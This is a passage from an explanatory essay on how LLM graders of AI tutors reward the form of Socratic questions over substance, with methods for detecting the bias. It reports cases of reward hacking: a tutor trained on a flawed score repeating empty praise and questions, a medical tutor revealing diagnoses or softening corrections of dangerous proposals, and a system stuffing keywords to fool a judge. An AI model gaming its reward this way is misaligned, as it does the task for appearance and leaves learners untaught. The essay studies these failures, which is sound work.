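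More surprisingly, in the blind comparison of human tutors and MWPTutor, the educators' preference for MWPTutor's scaffolding grew as the human tutor used more scaffolding turns. The average score was 0.18 for excerpts with one such turn, 0.41 for those with two and 1.28 for those with three. The human tutors had labelled these turns "probing" or "focus" themselves. *MathTutorBench* treats these labels as a sign of the better reply, but the educators did not see them. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues are unsure why the preference grew. The excerpts were only five turns long, so a tutor who spent most of them probing may have seemed to make little progress. Still, a tutor's intention to probe was a poor guide to how other educators judged the result.

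### How high agreement can hide form bias

In ordinary tutoring data, most replies that look Socratic also give the student something to think about, and most that don't look Socratic only tell or praise. A grader can therefore agree with experts by responding to either form or substance. The *MathTutorBench* reward model scored 84% on expert and novice replies, but this doesn't show which one it responded to, because the experts' versions differed from the novices' in both.

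Imagine 100 replies to the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, of the four kinds introduced earlier:

| | Gives the student something to reason about | Gives the student nothing to reason about |
|---|---|---|
| Has a question | 40, like A ("Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?") | 10, like B ("What do you think about your answer?") |
| Has no question | 10, like C ("2/5 is less than 1/2, yet you started with 1/2…") | 40, like D ("Good effort!") |

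Suppose the experts pass every reply with substance, and the grader passes every reply with a question mark. They agree on 80 of the 100 replies, and the correlation and kappa are both 0.6. That is slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.541 for usefulness, yet this grader ignores substance. It gets every reply like B or C wrong, but these make up only a fifth of the sample.

Scoring rules can hide poor judgement too. In *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) had five models assess 50 transcripts of real tutoring sessions, partly on how well tutors responded to students' errors. A model earned one point for a transcript if it matched the expert coders only on whether an error had occurred, and two if it also matched them on the quality of the tutor's response. If the model and the coders both found no error, the model earned two points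 automatically.

The five models scored between 73% and 77%. Students made errors in about half the transcripts, so a model that spotted every error but misjudged every tutor's response would have scored 75%. The five models missed some errors, so they must have judged some of the responses correctly, but the combined score doesn't show how many.

### Testing for form bias in existing ratings

A researcher who already has both model grades and expert ratings can look for form bias with some extra labelling and a regression, without collecting new replies.

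1. **Sort the replies.** People who haven't seen the grader's scores mark each reply for form and for substance, which gives the four groups in the table above.
2. **Compare the groups.** For each group, calculate the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score. A grader with form bias will overrate replies like B relative to replies like D, and may underrate replies like C relative to replies like A. Averages are safer here than correlations, which shrink when all the replies in a group are of similar quality.
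3. **Estimate the credit for each marker.** Fit a regression to the same differences across all the replies:

grader − expert = a + b₁·questions + b₂·hedges + b₃·prompts to reflect + c₁·length + c₂·disclosure + error

The first three variables are counts, and disclosure is 1 if the reply gives away the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The constant a measures the grader's general leniency. If b₁ is 0.5, the grader gives half a point more for each question than the experts do, with the other listed features held constant.

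In the earlier example, the grader overrated B by 1.5 points relative to D. B contains both a question and a prompt to reflect, so we can't tell from these two replies whether the question or the prompt caused the overrating. Separating the two also requires replies with a question but no prompt, such as A, and replies with a prompt but no question, such as "Take a moment to reflect on your approach."

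Longer replies have room for more questions, so without the length term, a grader that rewards length would appear to reward questions. Disclosure also needs its own term because replies that give the answer away tend to contain fewer questions. If the grader penalizes disclosure more than experts do, omitting that term would make b₁ too large.

The two sets of scores must also use the scale in the same way. If the experts' scores run from 2 to 4 and the grader's from 1 to 5, the grader will seem to overrate good replies and underrate bad ones. Good replies contain more questions, so the regression would show form bias even if the grader's scores were only more spread out. Converting both sets to the same average and spread before the regression largely prevents this. It also helps to compare replies only within the same conversation, as Abdulsalam and Aroyehun did. MRBench suits this well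 because it has eight or nine replies to each student mistake.

Even with these precautions, the result is correlational. Replies with more questions may also be warmer or clearer, and the grader may be overvaluing those qualities instead. It may also be rewarding a real merit that the experts missed. A positive b₁ shows that the grader rates replies with questions more generously than experts do, but not that the questions cause the difference. Showing that would require changing the questions while leaving the rest of the reply the same.

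### Problems with the expert standard

These comparisons treat expert ratings as the standard, but individual experts are not very consistent with one another. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the reliability of 0.82 for usefulness is for the average of six tutors' ratings. The usual conversion formula gives about 0.43 for a single tutor. Agreement was lower still in the blind comparison of tutors, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.25 depending on the quality being judged. The teachers who scored lesson activities agreed no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.016.

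Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree. This can happen when most scores are near the top of the scale, and the best-rated lesson system averaged 10.05 out of 11. If two teachers each give full marks 90% of the time, they will agree on at least 81% of activities by chance, and a few disagreements can bring kappa down to zero. But such scores are still a poor standard for a model grader, because they contain almost no variation for it to match.

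Raters also let their impression of one quality affect their ratings of others. In the blind comparison, one person's ratings of different qualities agreed more than different people's ratings of the same quality. Someone who found a tutor warm may therefore have rated its scaffolding higher too. These raters also did not see the student's original solution, which they would need to judge whether a tutor had addressed the actual error.

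Expert ratings can also favor particular wording. The coders working with Thomas and colleagues were meant to credit praise for effort over praise for results, but they accepted "great work" because it contains the word "work" and rejected "awesome job". A model trained to match these codes would have to learn the same distinction. Subtracting the expert score from the model's grade can't reveal a preference that the model and the experts share.

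Some raters are simply stricter than others, which causes trouble when different people rate different replies. If the strictest teacher happens to score most of the replies with questions, those replies will get low expert scores, and a fair grader will appear to overrate them. Statisticians deal with this using Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A version with several "facets" also estimates the severity of each rater. Leaving out terms for what the student asked, the model that Shin and colleagues used is

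log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − b − s

where p is the probability that a rater passes a reply on one criterion, θ is the quality of the reply, b is the difficulty of the criterion and s is the severity of the rater. When θ equals b, a rater with a severity of 0 passes the reply half the time. A strict rater with s = 1 passes it 27% of the time, and a lenient one with s = −1 passes it 73% of the time. The model can estimate these quantities separately as long as the raters score enough of the same replies.

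Correcting for the experts' strictness hardly mattered in the programming study, because the two were almost equally strict (severities of 0.036 and −0.036). They had trained together and met halfway through to check their standards. The difficulty estimates are harder to trust. They imply that identifying a mistake is much harder than giving guidance, yet both experts passed more replies for identifying the mistake (about 52%, against 40% for guidance).

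Researchers can enter a model grader into such an analysis as one more rater. A single severity figure would show whether it is strict or lenient overall, but form bias is leniency towards certain replies. Detecting it takes an extra term for each rater:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − b − s + λ·F

Here F is the number of form markers in the reply, and λ is how much the rater's leniency rises with each marker, with the experts' average set to zero. If the model grader's λ is 0.5, each additional question or hedge multiplies its odds of passing a reply by about 1.65, relative to an average expert judging the same reply.

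## Experiments that change only the form or only the substance of a reply

A researcher can test whether questions themselves raise a grader's scores by taking a reply to a student, adding a question, changing nothing else and having the grader score both versions. The student, the problem and the tone are the same in both, so a difference between the scores must come from the question or from chance, and chance averages out over many pairs. A regression on natural replies cannot show whether the questions themselves raise the scores.

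Comparing unedited replies can give a badly wrong estimate of how much a feature affects a grader's score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimated the average treatment effect of features such as length and sentiment on reward model scores, which is the mean change in score when a reply gains the feature and nothing else changes. For several leading reward models, the effect of length was much larger when comparing unedited long and short replies than when comparing edited versions of the same replies. Much of what researchers had called length bias may therefore have come from other differences between long and short replies. A preference for questions found in unedited replies could likewise shrink, or grow, when measured on edited versions of the same replies.

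### The two-by-two design

The simplest full test uses four replies to the same mistake, one for each combination of form and substance. Replies A to D, all to the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, are such a set. Their scores are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reply | Question? | Substance? | Grader | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? What does that tell you?" | Yes | Yes | 4.6 | 4.7 |
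| B: "What do you think about your answer?" | Yes | No | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| C: "2/5 is less than 1/2, yet you started with 1/2 and added something to it." | No | Yes | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| D: "Good effort! Fractions take practice, so keep going." | No | No | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The form effect is the mean change in score from adding form while the substance stays fixed:

form effect = ½ [ (A − C) + (B − D) ]

For the grader this is ½ (1.4 + 2.2) = 1.8, and for the experts it is ½ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75. Form bias is the grader's form effect minus the experts', so here it is 1.8 − 0.75 = 1.05 points. The substance effect works the same way in the other direction:

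substance effect = ½ [ (A − B) + (C − D) ]

That gives ½ (0.5 + 1.3) = 0.9 for the grader and ½ (2.5 + 2.2) = 2.35 for the experts. The grader responds too much to form and too little to substance. Spreading its scores more widely than the experts would not explain this, because that would make both effects larger.

The grader's scores for A and D are close to the experts' scores, so a developer who tried it only on good Socratic questions and plain encouragement would see little wrong. The trouble is in B and C. The grader puts B above C by 0.9 points, while the experts put C above B by 1.6. A little algebra on the two formulas shows when this happens:

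C − B = substance effect − form effect

A grader ranks the empty question above the useful statement exactly when its form effect is larger than its substance effect. Removing this grader's form bias would reduce its form effect to 0.75 and leave C ahead of B by only 0.15 points, so a developer would also have to make the grader more sensitive to substance.

The bias differs between the two rows. It is 0.5 points between A and C but 1.6 between B and D, so most of the undeserved credit goes to questions without substance. The average of 1.05 doesn't show this difference, so it's worth reporting both figures with it.

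### Checking what an edit changed

A and C are only a rough match, since C makes the comparison that A leaves to the student. The formula allows for this by subtracting the experts' form effect instead of assuming it should be zero. The command "Work out whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, then say what that tells you" would match A more closely, since it sets the same task without a question mark. B could likewise become "Tell me what you think about your answer." Experts would probably score these commands much like the questions, so almost any gap in the grader's scores would be bias. Both kinds of pair are worth testing, since real tutors also make statements like C.

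Length needs checking too. A and C have 12 and 15 words, while B and D have 7 and 8, so a grader that only scored longer replies higher would still show a substance effect. Trimming A and C or adding to B and D can even out the lengths, as long as the added words give the student nothing new to think about.

Researchers often have a language model write the edits, and the model may change more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues showed this with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that its first letter changed from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should not affect the reward. To correct for this, they use a second rewrite to reverse the requested change, then compare the two rewrites. Neither has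 typos, and in this case both scored −5.6.

Rewriting twice works if the side effects are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for questions. A model that turns A into a statement will tend to make the comparison for the student, as C does, and a model that turns C into a question will tend to remove the comparison. Each rewrite then changes how much the reply gives away as well as its form, and a second rewrite may not cancel that change.

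So someone has to read the edits. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had people rate answers before and after two kinds of prose rewrite to confirm that the quality had not changed. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, used a strong model to discard any pair in which the edit had reversed which answer was better. Using a model costs less than hiring raters, but a model that overrates questions could discard the wrong pairs. For tutoring replies, teachers could read each version separately and write down what the student still has to work out. If their notes differ for two versions that should have the same substance, the researchers have to discard the pair.

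A test that changes only form is also too easy to pass. A grader that gives every reply full marks, like the judge of lesson activities described earlier, has a form effect of zero. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of automated tests for LLM judges, guards against this by including edits that reverse a reply's meaning, which should flip the judge's decision, as well as edits that change only layout, phrasing or length, which should not.

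### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

An LLM judge may give the same reply different scores on different runs, and the size of the bias will vary from problem to problem. If a researcher tests n problems and has the grader score each set of four replies k times, the uncertainty in the average bias is roughly

variance = ( s²_problem + s²_run / k ) / n

where s_problem is the standard deviation between problems, including noise in the expert ratings, and s_run is the noise from a single run. Suppose s_problem is 1.2 and s_run is 1.0. With 50 problems and 10 runs each, the standard error is about 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval around the invented bias of 1.05 goes from 0.71 to 1.39. Scoring 200 problems once each takes fewer than half as many runs and cuts the standard error to 0.11, though the experts then have four times as many replies to rate. Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run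 noise, so they soon stop helping.

Several edited versions of one problem don't count as several independent problems. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) handled a similar difficulty with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws prompts at random, each with all its data, and recalculates the result each time.

When a judge compares two replies instead of scoring them separately, their order also affects the verdict. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text. Swapping the two replies changed 8% to 13% of the strongest models' verdicts on one benchmark and 39% of the weakest model's. An experimenter who always put the reply with the question first could mistake a preference for the first position for a preference for questions. Subramanian ran every pair in both orders, as did *Reliability without Validity* (2026) in its audit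 of 21 LLM judges for bias.

### Judges that mark down uncertain answers

The most direct evidence on hedges comes from factual question answering. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used 2,000 answers written by two AI systems. GPT-4o added either a confident phrase, such as "very confidently", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", and people then checked the edits and made them sound natural. Five LLM judges used a reference answer to decide whether each answer was correct. The added phrases did not change whether an answer was correct. The table gives the judges' accuracy on 844 correct answers from GPT-4.

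| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19 points on these answers and by 6.6 points on correct answers from the other system. Its accuracy rose on wrong answers because hedges made it more likely to mark any answer as incorrect. Across all 2,000 answers, its accuracy fell by about 10 points.

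Nine people did the same task on 100 of the questions, with three people judging each version. They were right 87.3% of the time with no added phrase, 87.3% with a confident phrase and 87.0% with a hedge, a drop equal to one extra mistake in 300 judgements. A sample of this size could miss a human effect of a few points, but is unlikely to miss one of 10 points. So on this task, GPT-4o's form bias for hedges was negative.

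The penalty was large enough to change which model looked better. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%.

### Why the same hedge might gain or lose marks

In these results, graders penalized tentative language, whereas critics of AI tutors tend to assume that graders reward it. The task may account for much of the difference. A judge that has to decide whether an answer is correct may treat doubt as a sign of error, and some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", came close to declining to answer. A tutor can use tentative language without expressing doubt about the answer, as in "It might help to check whether 2/5 is bigger than 1/2".

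A judge can also reward hedges because its rubric gives credit for them. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) scores AI tutors partly on tone. A correction earns the point if the tutor softens it with a hedge, praise or a guiding question, and loses it if the tutor just says "Wrong". The human annotators applied the same rule and agreed completely with the judge on a calibration set, so comparing their scores would show no form bias even if softening did nothing for students.

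Other criteria have the opposite effect. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025), a tutor's turn passes only if it leads the student to a particular inference without stating it. The researchers checked 88 turns by hand and found that their LLM judge consistently marked down rhetorical questions that only sought confirmation. The judge's criteria specified what the student had to infer, and a question like "Shouldn't it be 3/6 + 2/6?" reveals it.

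These studies used different models, replies and subjects, so they suggest but don't prove that the rubric determines whether a hedge raises or lowers the score. The model matters too, since GPT-4-turbo was slightly lenient towards hedged answers on the same task where GPT-4o was severe. A cleaner experiment would give one grader the same edited replies under two rubrics, one about correctness and one about support for the student, and test whether a hedge raises the score under one and lowers it under the other.

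It is risky to assume in advance whether a cue will raise or lower scores. Xu and colleagues added surface cues to answers and had seven LLM judges score them from 1 to 10. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that 92% of reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered its scores on all nine sets of questions. Across the seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while favourable ones raised them by only 0.02 to 0.24, even after the researchers excluded the two favourable cues that had backfired. If tutoring graders behave similarly, their form bias may partly consist of marking down statements. In the invented scores, for example, the grader gives A about the right mark but scores C 0.6 points lower than the experts do.

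Vagueness may be a better guide than hedging to how graders treat an empty question, because B doesn't express doubt about anything. It just fails to be specific. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested vagueness along with length, list formatting, jargon and flattery. For each feature they made 100 pairs of answers, one with more of the feature than the other, and collected three human judgements per pair. They used two measures:

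- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority.

Subtracting the human skew from the model's skew approximates form bias, measured in preferences instead of points. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time and people about 50%, a bias of 25 to 35 percentage points. The reward models and the LLM judges also favoured vague answers more than people did, and the reward models' miscalibration on vagueness was over 50%.

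Miscalibration alone would be a poor measure of bias. If a model and a group of people each chose the vaguer answer in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, miscalibration would be 100% and the difference in skew would be zero. The vagueness pairs were answers to questions about language-processing research, where readers want specifics, whereas a tutor sometimes has good reason to be less specific. The result therefore supports the suspicion about B but doesn't confirm it.

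### LLMBar and later tests of surface polish

Research on whether polish can fool LLM judges predates concern about Socratic form. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of replies in which one reply follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong reply tends to look better. They produced some of these wrong replies by giving a stronger model a similar but different instruction, so that it wrote fluent text on the wrong task. They kept the pairs that misled most of a panel of ChatGPT-based judges and then checked them by hand.

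Experts agreed with each other on 94% of the benchmark. GPT-4, then the strongest judge, chose correctly in 73.1% of the adversarial pairs with a plain prompt and 82.8% with the best prompting method. Judges based on ChatGPT did worse than guessing, though the way the pairs were selected put them at a disadvantage.

LLMBar showed that model judges can prefer attractive wrong answers to plain right ones. It can't measure the effect of form, because the two replies in a pair differ in content, in wording and often in which model wrote them. Zeng and colleagues also selected pairs that misled judges, so the error rates can't be used to estimate how often judges err on ordinary replies.

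Some current models do much better on this benchmark than GPT-4 did in 2023, when it averaged 77.2% with a plain prompt. In Subramanian's tests in late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning chose correctly in 91.4% of all 419 pairs, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning did so in 87.8%. Developers who need thousands of scores a day have good reason to use a cheap grader, but the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 chose correctly in only 74.2% of pairs.

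Later benchmarks come closer to the two-by-two design by separating style from content. In *RM-Bench* (2024), each right and wrong answer comes in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A strong judge can therefore pass most of LLMBar and still give some credit to style.

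Zhou and colleagues inserted 12 kinds of irrelevant cue into pairs of answers that people had already ranked, and tested 18 judges, including seven reward-type models. One cue, assertiveness, makes the worse answer sound certain. They count a changed verdict as bias only if the judge had chosen correctly before the edit, which separates bias from ignorance. A tutoring test would need the same check, because a grader that can't add fractions may overrate B because it doesn't know what is wrong with 2/5. The judges showed significant biases, which varied by model.

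*BiasScope* (2026) found ten biases in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to write misleading variants of an existing benchmark. Much larger commercial models also did significantly worse on the 1,178 pairs left after filtering than on the originals. A developer could search for preferred phrases with a cheap model in the same way, then try them on the grader actually in use. The filtering favoured pairs that caused mistakes, so, as with LLMBar, the results don't show how often the biases matter in ordinary use.

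### The missing test of tutoring graders

No published experiment seems to have tested a tutoring grader by adding or removing a question, or swapping a focused question for an empty one, while keeping the rest of the reply fixed and having experts rate every version. *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025) is the nearest controlled work in education. It tested LLM judges of study support and found biases towards longer replies, replies in a particular position and the judge's own writing. It did not test the effect of question form.

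The closest observation comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared an LLM judge with three annotators on 180 tutor turns. In one chemistry dialogue, the tutor tells the student that the answer is a supercritical fluid and asks, "Can you recall why we call it 'supercritical'?" The tutor then explains that the name has to do with passing a critical point on the phase diagram. The annotators gave no credit for scaffolding or for leaving the student something to do. The judge gave credit for both, even though under its rubric a question the tutor answers in the same turn earns nothing for scaffolding. Zhao and colleagues think the judge responded to the "surface presence of a question mark" and to the phrase "Can you recall".

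Both disagreements come from a single turn, and no one edited the turn to test the explanation. Agreement on the two criteria was otherwise fairly high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues point out that the error shouldn't affect their results, because they compare how the same tutor treats different groups of students, and the judge would overrate the tutor equally for each group. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a ranking of different tutors, because a tutor that often answers its own questions would gain more from the error than one that rarely does.

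Two edits to this turn would test their explanation. The first deletes the question and keeps the reason. This leaves the student with just as little to do, so the annotators' labels should stay at zero, but the judge's labels should drop from one to zero if it was giving credit for the question mark. The second deletes the reason and keeps the question, which gives the student something to work out. The annotators' labels should then rise to one, while the judge's stay at one.

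## What happens when a tutor is trained against a flawed score

If developers only use a grader to compare finished tutors, a bias towards question marks may lead them to rank a worse tutor above a better one. The bias does more harm when developers train a tutor on the same scores, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score, whether or not it deserves the points.

### How training enlarges a small error

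Tio and colleagues used a common training method in which the tutor attempts the same task several times and a judge scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The table applies this method to four replies to the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, using the same invented scores as before. Each figure is a reply's score minus the average of the four scores.

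| Reply | Grader | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? What does that tell you?" | +1.15 | +1.63 |
| B: "What do you think about your answer?" | +0.65 | −0.88 |
| C: "2/5 is less than 1/2, yet you started with 1/2 and added something to it." | −0.25 | +0.73 |
| D: "Good effort! Fractions take practice, so keep going." | −1.55 | −1.48 |

Both the grader's scores and the experts' scores would teach the tutor to write more replies like A and fewer like D. But the grader's scores also make the empty question more common and the useful statement rarer, while the experts' scores would do the opposite. This effect accumulates with each round of training.

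Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and training runs until the tutor can't improve its total any further, then

(odds of B over C after training) = (odds before training) × e^((score of B − score of C) / β)

The grader scores B 0.9 points higher than C. With β at 0.3, training multiplies the probability of B relative to C by about 20, and with β at 0.15, by about 400. A gap of less than one point on a five-point scale can therefore almost eliminate the better reply, C.

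A still scores highest, so a tutor that could always write A would learn to do so. But A depends on noticing that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2, and a tutor that tries to diagnose errors will sometimes misread the student. Suppose a failed attempt gets 3.1 from the grader and 2.0 from the experts. Under the grader, trying to write A pays better than writing B only if

4.6p + 3.1(1 − p) > 4.1

where p is the chance of success. The tutor has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. Under the experts' scores, 7% would be enough. B needs no diagnosis and suits every student, so a tutor that is weak at finding errors earns more by not looking for them. If the grader barely marks down badly aimed questions, as in the *MathTutorBench* example about sandwiches, the cheapest habit would instead be to ask about any step at all.

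Training also relies on the comparisons that graders make least reliably, because attempts by the same tutor tend to be alike. Chang and colleagues checked the reward model behind *PEARL* against teachers' preferences on 300 pairs of dialogues. The reward model agreed with the teachers on 94.3% of the pairs that another model had scored far apart, but on only 69.3% of the pairs with the closest scores.

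*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that chat messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a "love" reaction, since users tended to react at the end of a conversation. Training a chat model to earn more of these reactions raised the share of its messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes closed conversations for no reason. Follow-up questions fell by roughly half, because the reward favoured endings. Training can therefore make a verbal habit more or less common, depending on what is rewarded.

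The same thing can happen without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an AI contract reviewer's instructions to raise its scores from an LLM judge. Without being told, the system found that the judge favoured certain keywords, and it had the reviewer wrap every explanation in them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer got no better at finding faulty clauses. This is one case from a field report with small test sets.

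### A teaching score that rose as ratings fell

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, followed a teaching score from its design to training. Their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index measures how well a lesson plan suits a particular learner. A language model reads a short description of the learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it chooses one of four options for each of five decisions: the difficulty of the content, the type of task, the support, how the student takes part and the approach to the subject. The researchers used theories of learning to write fixed tables that give each option a value between −1 and +1 for each kind of learner. The index is the average value of the 25 choices.

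The researchers scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 scenarios, and it averaged +0.29. They couldn't retrain Gemini, so they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 scenarios paired with the highest-scoring choices.

Thirty-one educators then rated plans for 38 scenarios on a scale of 1 to 5, in two rounds several weeks apart. All had degrees in education and were taking a graduate course on AI in education. The first round used Gemini's plans. In the second, the trained model's plans replaced Gemini's in the 30 scenarios where Gemini had scored lowest, while the eight highest-scoring plans were left unchanged as a control. The educators did not know about the index or which plans had changed.

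| Plans | Index, first round | Index, second round | Rating, first round | Rating, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 replaced plans | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged plans | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The small rise for the unchanged plans was not statistically significant, so the educators had probably not become stricter between rounds. The change of model is also an unlikely explanation. Before training, Qwen scored almost the same as Gemini on the 30 scenarios and repeated its choices about as often, though no educator rated its plans.

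Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure can still be unsafe to train on. Their data support the claim that the measure was unsafe better than the claim that it was valid. Even before training, the educators rated the plans with the lowest index scores as highly as those with the highest. Because 90% of the first-round ratings were 4 or 5, there was little room for them to vary with the index, but they still provide no evidence that the index measured what the educators valued.

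### Why repeating one choice gives the best average

The trained model's plans scored well by repeating themselves because of how the index adds up its scores. For a learner who is building a skill and needs to remember and understand the material, the researchers' tables give task-type scores of 0.75 for repeated practice, 0.25 for building a first picture of the topic, −0.5 for applying it in context and −0.75 for connecting it with other ideas.

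1. The index scores each activity separately, so the value of an activity doesn't depend on what came before it.
2. The description of the learner never changes, so practice is worth 0.75 in the fifth activity just as it was in the first.
3. A plan with three rounds of practice, one first picture and one application scores (3 × 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.40 on this decision.
4. Replacing either of the other two activities with practice raises the average. Five rounds of practice score 0.75, and no other plan can match that.

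The same argument applies to each of the five decisions, as long as one option scores higher than the others. Better values in the tables would only change which option the model repeats. A real learner would presumably have learned something by the third round of practice and need a different task, but the index cannot represent that.

The highest-scoring training examples therefore repeated one option throughout for each decision. The trained model did the same in every case, including 200 scenarios outside its training data. It also gave all 200 of those learners repeated practice as the type of task, which cut its score on that decision from 0.24 to 0.04. Gains on the other four decisions still raised the overall index from 0.30 to 0.42. A developer watching only the average would have seen adaptivity improve, even though the model had stopped adapting the type of task to the learner.

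Versions of the model trained to keep some variety achieved at most about a third of the gain. When the researchers rescored the plans as if the learner progressed from one activity to the next, the trained plans' advantage over the originals shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. The originals still did not score higher, even though the educators had clearly preferred them.

### What the educators objected to

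Two coders read a sample of the educators' comments on the weakest aspect of each plan. They found complaints of monotony in 19% to 25% of the comments on the trained plans and in no more than 3% of those on the originals. Educators who complained of monotony rated the trained plans 2.2 on average, compared with 3.2 among those who did not. The trained model had described the five activities in different words, so the educators had noticed repeated choices rather than repeated wording.

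Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz warn that monotony may not explain the whole fall in ratings. The training examples took their descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the trained model copied those phrases almost word for word. Its descriptions were shorter than Gemini's and hardly mentioned the learner. The share of words in the descriptions that also appeared in the learner's own description fell from 21% to 3%. Even educators who didn't mention monotony rated these plans well below 4.46, so the generic descriptions may have caused much of the fall. Pairing the repeated choices with descriptions written for each learner would separate the two effects.

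This experiment is only indirect evidence about Socratic tutors. The index scored lesson-design choices from a fixed table, so no model graded anything, and none of the choices was a question to a student. The researchers also gave the model the best-scoring answers to copy, so the study doesn't show that a tutor would find the repetitive strategy by itself.

The arithmetic about averages applies to a tutor if its grader scores each reply without considering the earlier ones. Even then, a tutor couldn't keep asking A, because the best specific question usually changes when the student answers, but it could keep asking B, which fits any answer. A grader that reads the whole conversation could mark B down the third time the tutor asks it, but only if its criteria justify that.

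### Habits that trained tutors picked up

The closest report of a tutor learning repetitive questioning comes from a small experiment by Tio and colleagues. They used the five-quality score described earlier to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. In their published example, the student says that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle if you know two sides. The trained tutor replies "That's a great insight!", repeats the student's claim and asks whether the theorem applies to right triangles. In its next turn, it repeats the praise, restates what the student has said and asks about right triangles again.

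Tio and colleagues label this dialogue repetitive questioning and decided not to deploy the tutor. The question about right triangles does hint at the condition the student left out, but it doesn't address the mistake about the perimeter, and the praise implies that the student was correct. In their example from before training, the same model asks the student to explain why the formula applies specifically to right triangles, which is a better question. But they judged the tutors by reading transcripts informally and did not count how often the trained one repeated itself.

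The trained tutor affirmed a student's factual error or failed to correct it 40 times in about 148,000 words, the lowest rate per word of the six models tested. The untrained model did so once in 679 words. That sample is too small for a useful comparison, so the counts don't show whether training made the tutor more likely to agree with mistakes.

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two other habits from early experiments with a tutor for groups of medical students. When the reward depended on whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections, even after a student had proposed something dangerous. In both cases the tutor found an easier way to earn the reward than teaching. The paper does not report how often either habit appeared.

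Their final reward scores the form of the guidance, the tutor's private analysis of each student, and clinical accuracy and safety. If a response contains a medical error, is unsafe or breaks the required format, a veto replaces its reward with −15. The veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and to under 2% later. Without the veto, the tutor's score for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while its score for teaching strategy barely changed.

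The veto works well against unsafe agreement but does little about empty questions. "What does everyone make of that?" contains no medical claim that could be wrong. The question should trigger the veto if a student has just proposed a harmful treatment, because it fails to correct them, but it probably would not after an ordinary mistake. The reward also gives credit for asking the group an open-ended question "rather than a statement or answer". A separate part of the score covers the analysis of each student, but students never see that analysis, so a tutor could diagnose an error correctly and still ask a vague question.

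The final tutor showed no sign of doing this. In 300 simulated cases where one student was set up to make an error, that student acknowledged and corrected it in the next turn 88.5% of the time. Like Wang and colleagues' HeuristicEdu tutor, the final tutor improved under a reward that partly credits form.

### Which safeguards would stop empty questions

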